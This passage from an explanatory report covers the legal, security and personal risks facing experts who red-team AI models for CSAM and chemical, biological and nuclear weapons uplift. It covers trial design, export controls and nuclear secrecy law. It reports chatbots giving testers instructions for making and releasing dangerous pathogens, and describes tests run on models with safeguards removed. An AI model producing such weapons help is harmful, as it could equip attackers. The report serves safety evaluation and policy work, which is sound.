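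Testing for CSAM could have much worse consequences than losing an account. An independent tester's request looks the same as an offender's, and a company that finds an apparently illegal image has to report it. The investigation of Anderegg began with a report from Meta and led to a search of his home. A researcher might eventually convince the police that the work was genuine, but by then they would have seized every computer in the house.

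Independent researchers also worry about hacking laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation, but it is unclear how far this applies to someone who has an account and breaks a model's rules. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing certain technical protections. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, US officials have clarified that techniques for testing AI's trustworthiness don't violate section 1201. Researchers could still face a ban or a lawsuit on other grounds.

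*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

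These promises could work well against the risks that companies control. A company can choose not to enforce its terms of service. Its permission can also affect whether someone has committed a hacking offence, because that offence requires a lack of authorisation.

A company can't authorise a researcher to make CSAM, because the state prosecutes CSAM offences to protect children, whether or not the company gave permission. A researcher who mistakes a company's safe harbour for complete legal protection could be in more legal danger than one who has no safe harbour and avoids the subject.

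Governments can make stronger promises. Newser, summarising Pfefferkorn's *New York Times* essay, notes that the US Justice Department moved in 2022 to protect good-faith security researchers. The department told federal prosecutors not to charge them under the hacking statute. A similar policy for CSAM tests would probably be quicker to introduce than a new law, but it would be less secure, because a later administration could withdraw it and state prosecutors could ignore it.

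The existing proposals would still leave most independent researchers without legal protection. Pfefferkorn's safe harbour would cover employees and contractors, and the UK plans to authorise only a few organisations. There is good reason for these limits, since an offender caught with illegal images could otherwise claim to be a researcher. But outsiders will have to trust companies' reports of how their models perform on direct tests, or rely on the authorised bodies to publish their findings.

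## What weapons experts do in uplift tests and what it costs them

A fully realistic test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon could produce a weapon, just as testing an image generator for CSAM could produce CSAM. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use a proxy task, a safer or incomplete version of the dangerous one, and rely on domain experts to interpret the results.

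Experts design and grade these uplift tests, question models directly, and write question sets that software can reuse. All of this involves handling weapons-relevant knowledge, and much of it involves writing that knowledge down.

### How an uplift test works

Experts first choose a task, which has to be safe but difficult for the same reasons that making a weapon is difficult. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. One task was to produce a virus that laboratories use in gene therapy and that isn't known to cause disease. In other tests, participants only write a plan.

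Experts also write scoring rubrics. In an April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes one with 96 points and 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

The organisers then recruit participants and assign them, usually at random, to use either the model and the internet or only the internet. They need this comparison because a model that repeats what people can easily find online adds little to the danger. Developers may remove the model's safeguards for the test, as Anthropic has done, to find out the most it could contribute. Participants may therefore read replies that the safeguards are meant to keep from the public.

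*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting uplift tests, warns that participants may share information with each other or use commercial AI tools after hours. Either could spoil the comparison. Using outside AI tools could also be a security problem in a weapons test, since a participant who types the task into a chatbot at home has given it to another company.

Finally, experts grade the results without knowing who used the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 non-experts planned imaginary chemical, biological or radiological attacks or the smuggling of nuclear material, and 67 experts graded the plans. The group sizes imply about 700 plans. At least four experts read each one, so the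 average grader read more than 40.

### Measuring uplift

The simplest measure of uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 18 of 100 without it, the uplift is 12 percentage points, although with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24.

Some studies report a ratio instead, which can give a very different impression. In this example, the model makes success 1.7 times as likely. If only three people had succeeded with the model and one without it, the ratio would be 3, but the uplift would be two points.

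In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5.2% of people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But only nine people finished the sequence, and the group with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all.

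*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from 57 novices who answered biology questions and did related work on a computer. With AI, their accuracy rose about 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be an odds ratio, because the second accuracy is only roughly 3.4 times the first.

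These two trials measured different things, since answering a question about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work.

Very small trials are even harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares ten people who used a new model, Beam, with ten who used a rival, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one or two people produced nearly all of the difference, since nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

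### Expert probing and question sets

In expert probing, specialists question a model themselves. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen, including virologists, immunologists and two people with experience of defending against chemical weapons. They worked through imaginary attacks with the model, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

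Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they can find dangers that beginners would miss. But probing has no control group, so the rating depends on the expert's sense of what they could have done without the model. Several of Anthropic's experts thought the model was most helpful on subjects the user knew least about. One cautioned that people may just be worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

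Once experts have written a test's questions and answer key, a developer can run it on every new model without asking them again, though each developer that runs it may need a copy of the key. According to OODA Loop's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, researchers consulted virologists to create a very difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

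| Work | What experts bring | What they see | What they create |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designing a task | Knowledge of which steps defeat beginners | Colleagues' ideas for tasks | A task that shows what experts consider difficult |
| Writing a rubric | The correct method and the usual mistakes | Colleagues' corrections | A list of right answers and serious errors |
| Grading | Judgement about what would work | Participants' plans | Scores, and sometimes explanations |
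| Probing a model | Questions that a beginner wouldn't think of | Replies from a model without safeguards | Transcripts with ratings and notes |
| Writing a question set | Practical knowledge that is hard to find online | Other experts' questions | Questions with an answer key |

### Why an expert's notes can be more dangerous than a model's reply

A model's answer to a question about weapons usually mixes correct and incorrect statements, and a beginner can't tell which are which. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each step of a ten-step procedure right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Someone who followed the procedure and failed might not know which step to change.

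If an expert marks eight steps as correct and two as wrong, the attacker can ignore the eight and concentrate on the two, even if the expert has not written any corrections. Confirming that an answer is right is therefore a disclosure in itself, because it gives the attacker a good reason to believe the answer, which the model could not provide.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an account of an early uplift trial, reports that dangerous information was easier to find online than the researchers had expected. They still withheld their rubric and most details of their tasks.

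Journalists showed Anthropic some alarming chats for The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at the company, responded by distinguishing "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. An expert's marks on such text can supply part of what is missing.

The questions are sensitive too. A set of 100 difficult questions shows where experts think an attacker would get stuck, and a transcript shows how an expert responds when an answer doesn't look right. A collection of graded transcripts can be more sensitive than any one of them, because it may cover steps that no single conversation did.

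Researchers have found ways to make their records less useful to an attacker. OpenAI based each of its five tasks on a different process and biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. The researchers who tested Beam tried to write a rubric that would not itself be an information hazard. Gupta and colleagues told graders to give scores without supplying missing details or explaining which steps were wrong. They said they needed only the scores, but the rule also kept corrections out of the files.

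If an expert scores a plan 7 out of 10 without explaining why, the developer will find it harder to work out what the model should stop saying, and another expert can't easily check the score.

A leaked record would not make every reader dangerous. Most participants in Hong and colleagues' study failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and AI models without some of the usual safeguards. An answer key would probably be more useful to a team that already had laboratory skills and needed to solve a few specific problems.

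### How published trials protected people and information

Later work followed the pattern of two trials from 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Fifteen small teams played attackers over seven weeks, with each member working up to 80 hours. Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan, and access to a model made no statistically significant difference to the scores. OpenAI's trial also found no significant uplift from GPT-4, although average accuracy was somewhat higher with it.

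Their precautions differed more than their results did, and so have those of the trials since.

| Trial | People who did the tasks | Precautions described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 15 teams of researchers | A protected computer network; no security clearances or classified information |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Criminal background checks, US citizenship or permanent residence, NDAs, and confidentiality training |
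| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Ethics approval, laboratory safety training, and an expert board that authorised publication |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Code names for question sets; most answer keys withheld from staff who collected the data |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 527 non-experts | A survey covering citizenship, affiliations and education, and manual checks of eligibility |
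| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with PhDs, in groups of 6 to 12 | None described alongside the trials |

OpenAI described its trial in the most detail. Its expert participants worked at a secure site, where staff watched them and took their phones. The company deliberately kept the trial small, because every repetition would create another group of people who knew more about biological threats. With 100 participants, the trial could detect only very large effects.

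Later trials may have used precautions that their papers don't mention. Hong and colleagues' eligibility rules, for example, don't list a criminal background check, although their proxy tasks were less sensitive than OpenAI's. Zhang, Knight and colleagues kept answer keys from some staff to avoid biasing the results, which also reduced the number of people who could leak the keys.

When a developer outsources parts of an uplift trial, sensitive material may pass through several organisations, and the developer then depends on the security of all of them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic recruited participants through SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

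Most of these precautions protect the public from leaks and misuse, and do little for a participant or grader who finds the work distressing. Like other red-teamers, participants in uplift tests may have to play a malicious role. Gupta and colleagues gave theirs a one-page profile of an attacker, including his life history and how he became radicalised, and had them write plans in the first person. Sessions lasted up to six hours. Facilitators checked on participants and solved technical problems, but the paper doesn't report how anyone felt afterwards. It explains how the researchers chose the graders but describes no support for them.

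### What experts have said about the work

An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The New York Times reports that one evening in 2025 the chatbot told him how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it for the greatest effect. It answered questions that he "hadn't thought to ask", and he was so shaken that he went for a walk.

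The text frightened Relman because he could tell that it might work, so his distress differed from that of someone who reads racist abuse. A reader without his training might have found it dull or assumed it was nonsense, so expertise may make this kind of material more upsetting. His account describes one person's immediate reaction and doesn't show lasting harm or how many other experts have felt the same.

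Secrecy is also a documented burden. Relman thought the safeguards that the company added after his tests were insufficient, but the public can't check his claim because a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot. He also asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name, so he would have had to leave out important details even without an agreement. He could still describe how the experience had felt without revealing anything dangerous.

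Experts also worry that news coverage of their work could guide an attacker. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, gave The New York Times some of his conversations with chatbots but held back others as too dangerous. He and other scientists spoke to the newspaper despite this fear because they hoped public attention would push companies to make their products safer.

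Researchers face a similar choice about publishing results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their paper creates an "attention hazard", since telling people that AI can help novices with dangerous biology may prompt some of them to try it. They decided that hiding the finding would be worse because governments and developers could not prepare for a risk they didn't know about. They left out operational details and published mostly aggregate results.

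These documented worries are about publicity. Experts may also worry about an answer key they wrote or a transcript they can no longer control. This is an inference, but it seems reasonable, particularly for people who have spent their careers trying to prevent such weapons. If they came to believe they had helped an attacker, they could suffer moral injury.

### Responsibility for a mistaken verdict

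A few experts can strongly influence whether a company treats a model as dangerous. Anthropic's April 2026 report says the company would see a meaningful sign of its higher danger level for chemical and biological weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4. With 12 experts, four such scores would be enough. The company also considers uplift trials and automated tests.

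*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably fell below this level. But the reviewers worried that the verdict depended heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They recommended recruiting more experts, which would reduce the effect of any one person's mistakes but also let more people see the sensitive material.

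The judgements are getting harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than those about earlier models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think even experts may soon be unable to evaluate models reliably. An expert who knows less than the model about part of a problem could miss a serious danger or believe a mistake that the model states confidently.

If experts wrongly judge a model safe, it might help someone carry out an attack, but if they overstate the danger, the developer may block answers that would have helped medical researchers. Experts often disagree. Google's biologists judged that the chats Esvelt had obtained from Gemini were not harmful, while an outside biosecurity expert who read transcripts from several chatbots called some of their strategies "remarkably creative and realistic".

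The influence of a few experts is well documented, but its emotional effect on them is inferred. Experts may be reassured that the company makes the final decision, but they will rarely learn whether they were right. Biological attacks are uncommon, so a year without one after a model's release could mean that the experts judged it correctly, that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried. Weapons experts may therefore seldom get the kind of feedback that was linked to lower distress in content moderators.

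### Careers, travel, theft and coercion

There is a little evidence about careers. A scientist in the American Midwest told The New York Times that a chatbot had given him thousands of words of instructions for making a dangerous virus. He asked not to be named because he feared professional reprisal. This shows that he was afraid, but not that anyone has punished a scientist for speaking out.

The other career harms described here are inferred. Academics get jobs and promotions largely by publishing, and an expert who spends three months writing a confidential question set may have nothing to publish from it. Consulting fees and early access to models may make up for this, but they also give the expert a reason not to criticise the company in public. An established professor can probably take the risk more easily than a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract.

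The danger of theft or coercion is also an inference, based on the value of what experts know. A hacker might try to steal an answer key from an expert's laptop. A hostile government or criminal group could offer the expert money or threaten their family. Secure storage protects the file, but experts will still remember the answers they wrote after the contract ends.

Travel could increase these risks, since border officials may search an expert's laptop and a foreign security service may take an interest in the expert. Careful experts might leave their devices at home or turn down a conference. Sharing controlled knowledge abroad can also bring legal penalties. But testing an AI model may add little to the restrictions already faced by people who work on nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens.

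Naming experts in a paper helps their careers and lets readers judge whether the testers were qualified, but it may also make the experts easier to target, because an attacker could use the names to decide whom to approach. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the experts' qualifications without their names, as Gupta and colleagues did for their graders, but the experts would then have to give up public recognition.

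## Laws on weapons-relevant knowledge

An expert who writes an answer key for a test of a model's weapons knowledge, or corrects the model's reply, creates a document that several laws may restrict. Honest testers have more protection under most weapons laws than under CSAM laws, because prosecutors usually have to prove that someone meant to help an attacker or had a dangerous substance, and most testers have only text.

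The biggest legal risks for honest testers come from sharing or saving material. In the US, a company can owe a large civil penalty for showing a document to a colleague who isn't authorized to see it, even if nobody meant any harm. In the UK, saving sufficiently useful text can be a crime unless the tester has a reasonable excuse.

### Nuclear secrets and The Progressive

Restricted Data is the US statutory category for controlled nuclear weapons information. According to *Restricted Data*, the Department of Energy's summary of the definition, it includes all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Because the definition applies regardless of who produced the information, it can cover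 information that the government has never held, which lawyers call "born secret".

The best-known dispute over this idea began in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland finished an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and energy department employees and said that all his sources were unclassified. The government replied that the article combined concepts that nobody had published together before.

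In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin recounts that on 9 March he temporarily banned the magazine from disclosing any Restricted Data in the article. Later that month he granted a preliminary injunction. He thought that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that wrongly allowing publication could lead to thermonuclear war.

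Other newspapers then published the information, and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October. The magazine printed its article in November.

In this case, a trial judge temporarily blocked an article because of how it combined public facts. No higher court decided whether he was right, and other courts don't have to follow his ruling. Because the case was civil, it also didn't decide whether writing the article or showing it to a colleague would have been a crime.

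### Whether a model's reply can be Restricted Data

Language models combine public facts much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a reply explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if every fact in it came from a public source. They also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb from public information in 1976 and whose work the government classified.

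Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that courts would hold someone liable for such a reply. This seems too confident, partly because US federal regulations (eCFR) require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine in writing whether information that private individuals generated without a government contract is Restricted Data. Neither official can delegate this decision.

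It is unclear whether private information becomes Restricted Data only when a senior official decides that it is, or whether the Atomic Energy Act covers it from the start and the official merely confirms this. The requirement that a senior official decide personally supports the first reading, under which a reply that a tester saved last week is almost certainly not Restricted Data. The definition's reference to "all" data supports the second. *The Progressive* case didn't resolve the question.

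It is also unclear whether these laws would cover a wrong answer about bomb design. Most testers couldn't tell whether the answer was wrong, and asking an expert to check it might create a more sensitive document.

An expert's confirmation raises the same problem here as in biology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), from an older edition of the rules, barred people with authorised access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information that had become public. The government evidently thought that confirmation could reveal a secret. The policy didn't apply to a physicist who had never had access, but if that physicist marked a bomb design as correct, the mark could still be information about weapons design under the Act's broad definition. An attacker would learn less from this mark than from one by a former weapons designer, whose judgement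 might rest on secret test results.

### Which nuclear disclosures are crimes

The first three offences below are in the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section after it. The last is in the Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*.

| Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
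| Communicating it to anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either purpose | 10 years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring it | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Current or former government staff, contractors or licensees telling an unauthorised person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the person isn't authorised | $12,500 fine |

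A tester who elicits a bomb design to find out whether a model's safeguards work doesn't intend to injure the US, so getting the answer probably isn't a crime. Sharing it is legally riskier because "reason to believe" that it will cause harm is enough for a conviction. Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren seemed to assume the magazine had reason to expect harm once he found that the article could cause it. They suggest that a court could treat AI developers similarly, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models.

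That argument is stronger against a company releasing a model than against a tester. A tester who knows that attackers might misuse a model still has little reason to believe that a colleague will. Emailing the same file to 50 unvetted contractors would be harder to defend. The law also makes no exception for friendly countries, so sending a bomb design to an allied government's AI institute could be risky too.

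The offence with the smallest penalty requires no hostile purpose. It covers many of the people best qualified to grade a model's answers to nuclear questions, such as retired weapons scientists. A scientist who corrects a model's mistake using Restricted Data learned at work may have committed this offence if an unauthorised person reads the correction, even if everyone involved was trying to make the model safer.

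A company can't exempt red-teamers from laws on weapons-relevant knowledge. The US Department of Energy can authorise people to handle Restricted Data and can declassify information that is safe to publish. A developer can also arrange for government specialists to do the sensitive testing.

The U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the Act. A developer could object on free speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, and that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts are usually very suspicious of prior restraints, but a court still issued an injunction against *The Progressive*.

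### How US export controls apply to a test

Export controls are a more ordinary problem because a tester can break them without leaving the building. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how two sets of rules apply.

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. This can include unpublished information about producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and the "technical data" needed to make or operate them. A discussion of how a model could help weaponise anthrax might fall under ITAR.

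Under both sets of rules, releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the US is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A red-teamer in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California may have exported them to the UK. Green card holders don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose, so a company needs to know its testers' immigration status as well as their citizenship.

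These laws apply to text even when a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, with help from an ITAR expert, on models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The researchers asked straightforward questions and did not try to defeat the safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the results show a real legal problem but are much weaker evidence of physical danger.

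Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, although ITAR defines "public" more narrowly. A reply that repeats a textbook would normally be excluded. But a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and sending a reply to one user doesn't publish it. An expert's confidential notes are even less likely to qualify for the exclusion.

The exclusion for fundamental research usually won't help either. It covers research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and ITAR limits it to work at US universities. A company that makes testers sign NDAs and keeps their answer keys secret would struggle to argue that its research is open. Precautions that protect the public from leaks can therefore make the exclusions harder to use.

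The government can impose civil penalties on people who didn't know they were exporting anything. The penalty for each violation can reach about $375,000 under the EAR and about $1.3 million under ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The EAR also bans Americans anywhere in the world from knowingly doing things that "may assist or benefit" biological weapons production without permission. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing shouldn't count as assistance, because its purpose is to prevent misuse. They want the Commerce Department to confirm this, since some researchers may worry they could go to prison for eliciting an answer.

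CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that "knowledge" of a forbidden use under the EAR can include awareness that the use is highly probable. Testers who deliberately avoid the facts may also count as knowing them. A chemist hired by an unknown client through an online platform to write weapons questions should therefore find out who will receive the answers.

### A foreign colleague on a shared server

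An American chemist in Boston might grade a model's answers about chemical weapons, then save the answers and her comments on a US server that a foreign colleague in the same office can open.

She first needs to know what the file contains. If an answer only repeats published chemistry, sharing it is probably lawful. But her comments are new, and a note explaining why a production step would fail might count as controlled information, even if the answer came entirely from public websites. A score alone is much less likely to count. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to score plans without correcting them, which might therefore reduce legal risk as well as the danger from a leak.

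Next, she has to work out which rules apply. The EAR would usually cover information about producing an industrial chemical that is also a weapons ingredient, while ITAR would probably cover information about a nerve agent developed for war. A single spreadsheet could easily contain both kinds of information.

Saving the file doesn't necessarily export it. Both agencies said in 2016 that a foreign person's theoretical access to controlled information is not a release. But if her colleague opens the file and can read the information, that is a release, and whoever gave him access may be responsible. If the server were abroad, uploading the file could itself be an export, although both sets of rules exempt properly encrypted data.

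Whether she needs a licence then depends on her colleague.

| Colleague | Published chemistry | Unpublished production details under the EAR | Military technical data under ITAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian with a green card | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Canadian on a work visa | No licence | Usually no licence | State Department authorisation |
| South African on a work visa | No licence | Usually a Commerce Department licence | State Department authorisation |

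The EAR are more lenient towards Canadians because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. ITAR has some exemptions for Canada, the UK and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues say that these exemptions exclude information about biological agents, and the same appears to be true of chemical agents. Under the EAR, a person's nationality is based on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, whereas ITAR also counts citizenships they used to hold. A Canadian who was born in Iran could therefore be treated as Canadian under the EAR and as both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR.

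If neither of them realised that the file was controlled, prison is very unlikely, but their employer could still owe a civil penalty. The safest solution is to keep the comments in a folder that her colleague can't open until a lawyer has checked them. The company could also apply for a licence, but a first application can take a month or more, which is a long time when a developer wants to finish testing in a few weeks. However, both agencies can approve repeated transfers to the same people over several years.

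The company could avoid most of this work by using only American testers. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this would make tests worse, because many leading specialists are foreign. Using only Americans would also leave a smaller group to do the grading and bear any distress it causes.

### Chemical and biological weapons offences

US laws on chemical and biological weapons mostly concern physical substances. Some of the offences they create require a harmful purpose, while others apply even to a scientist who means no harm.

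| US offence | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty | What makes the conduct lawful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon (18 U.S.C. § 175(a)) | Knowledge, and a weapons purpose | Life in prison | A peaceful purpose |
| Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies (§ 175(b)) | Knowledge of possession | 10 years | Genuine research or another peaceful purpose |
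| Possessing certain listed agents without registration (§ 175b) | Knowledge of possession | 5 years | Federal registration |
| Making or possessing the smallpox virus (§ 175c) | Knowledge; no weapons purpose needed | Life, with a minimum of 25 years | Authority from the US health secretary |
| Making or possessing a chemical weapon (§ 229) | Knowledge; the definition depends on the chemical's intended purpose | Any number of years, or life or death if someone dies | Peaceful or protective purposes, in suitable types and quantities |
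| Teaching or distributing information on making a weapon of mass destruction (§ 842(p)) | Intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to | 20 years | No permission needed without that intent or knowledge |

A tester who only reads and writes text will rarely have to worry about the first five offences. They matter more in laboratory trials, where participants might make something prohibited. Hong and colleagues avoided most of the problem by having novices produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. An organisation that ran a more realistic trial could break the law even if it aimed to prevent an attack, because working with a listed agent without registration can be a crime.

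The last offence does cover text, but it applies only if the tester wants someone to commit a violent crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Someone who writes an answer key for a safety team meets neither condition. Carelessly publishing the key could be dangerous without being a crime under this law, although it might violate export controls.

The US therefore appears to have no general crime of merely possessing information about chemical or biological weapons, a major difference from the UK.

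### United Kingdom

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew they had the record and knew what kind of information it contained, as the House of Lords explained in *R v G* (2009). They don't have to prove that the defendant supported terrorism. The information must also, by its nature, be of practical help to terrorists, so a train timetable doesn't count, even though a bomber might use one. A model's detailed answer about releasing a toxic chemical could count, and an expert's corrected version would be a clearer case.

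People with a reasonable excuse are not guilty. The Act names journalism and academic research as examples but allows others. A university researcher who tests a model therefore has a fairly clear defence. Someone testing for a company has to rely on the general wording, although preventing terrorists from getting help seems like a strong excuse. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. They also need consent from the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring the case.

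Testers who rely on the defence still face some uncertainty, because nobody issues a permit for this work in advance. The testing defences planned under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* concern sexual material, so they don't appear to help. A contractor could strengthen their position by keeping written instructions from the developer and storing the material only on the developer's system. They would find it much harder to explain copies still on a personal laptop six months after the contract ended.

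Sharing the material can be a separate offence, also punishable by up to 15 years in prison, if the sender intends to encourage or assist terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, disclosing information that might endanger the security of nuclear sites or material is punishable by up to seven years if the person intends to endanger that security or is reckless about doing so.

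The UK's main chemical and biological weapons offences carry life sentences. Like most of the American ones, they deal with weapons and agents, and they allow work for peaceful purposes. Simply grading a model's answers shouldn't violate them.

British export controls are less restrictive for a team of mixed nationalities in one office, because the UK has no general deemed-export rule. If the chemist and her South African colleague both worked in London, she could usually show him controlled information without an export licence from the government's Export Control Joint Unit. She would need a licence if she knew that someone might use the information in a weapons programme abroad. She might also need one if he opened the file during a trip to Johannesburg, since electronic transfers out of the country count as exports. People can break the rules unintentionally, but the maximum sentence,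 10 years, is for deliberate evasion.

### What governments have said and done

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to remove legal obstacles to safety testing. Its chief global affairs officer wanted the Commerce and State Departments either to issue general authorisations for CBRN safety work with vetted staff or to confirm that companies didn't need them (Lehane, 2025). Whether companies needed authorisation was presumably unclear even to OpenAI's lawyers.

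Bloomfield and colleagues recommend similar guidance, along with narrow exceptions for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. Such exceptions would help large developers most. A freelance virologist or a small university team might struggle to meet the conditions, even though their tests could be just as useful.

Neither department appears to have issued such guidance by early December 2026. The Commerce Department has acted on AI in other ways, but its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly restricts access to computing power.

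The department has also shown that it can shut foreign testers out of a model altogether. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and DW reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes this as the government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The concern was hacking, not biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate users by citizenship, so it disabled the models for everyone.

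The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which said that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer required a licence. A foreign tester can now use Mythos 5 without a licence, but this doesn't permit sharing everything the model writes. A detailed answer about a military nerve agent could still be controlled technical data.

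No prosecutor in the US or the UK is publicly known to have charged anyone under these laws for testing an AI model in good faith. The lack of known charges is more reassuring about prison than about civil penalties, because companies can settle export cases without a trial and often report their own violations. A developer that discovers it showed controlled answers to a foreign tester must decide whether to tell the government. Reporting usually reduces the penalty, but it reveals a violation that the government might never have noticed.

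## Vetting and secure handling of weapons-related testing

Whether controlled answers stay away from the wrong readers depends on decisions made before testing starts, such as whom the organisation recruits, which computers they use and who keeps the files. A developer can hire its own experts or a specialist firm. It can also give the model to a government body with security-cleared staff, or to an agency that already holds weapons secrets and reports back only what the developer is allowed to know.

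### From recruitment to publication

Recruiters first need to verify applicants' identities. This matters most when experts apply through an online platform, where an impostor could use a real virologist's name and publication list. A criminal record check can then exclude someone with a violent past, but a person planning a first crime would pass. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for the US Army for years. He died before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested that conclusion.

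Some organisations also limit recruitment by nationality, as OpenAI did in its 2024 trial. This avoids most deemed-export problems, but nationality is weak evidence of whether someone is trustworthy.

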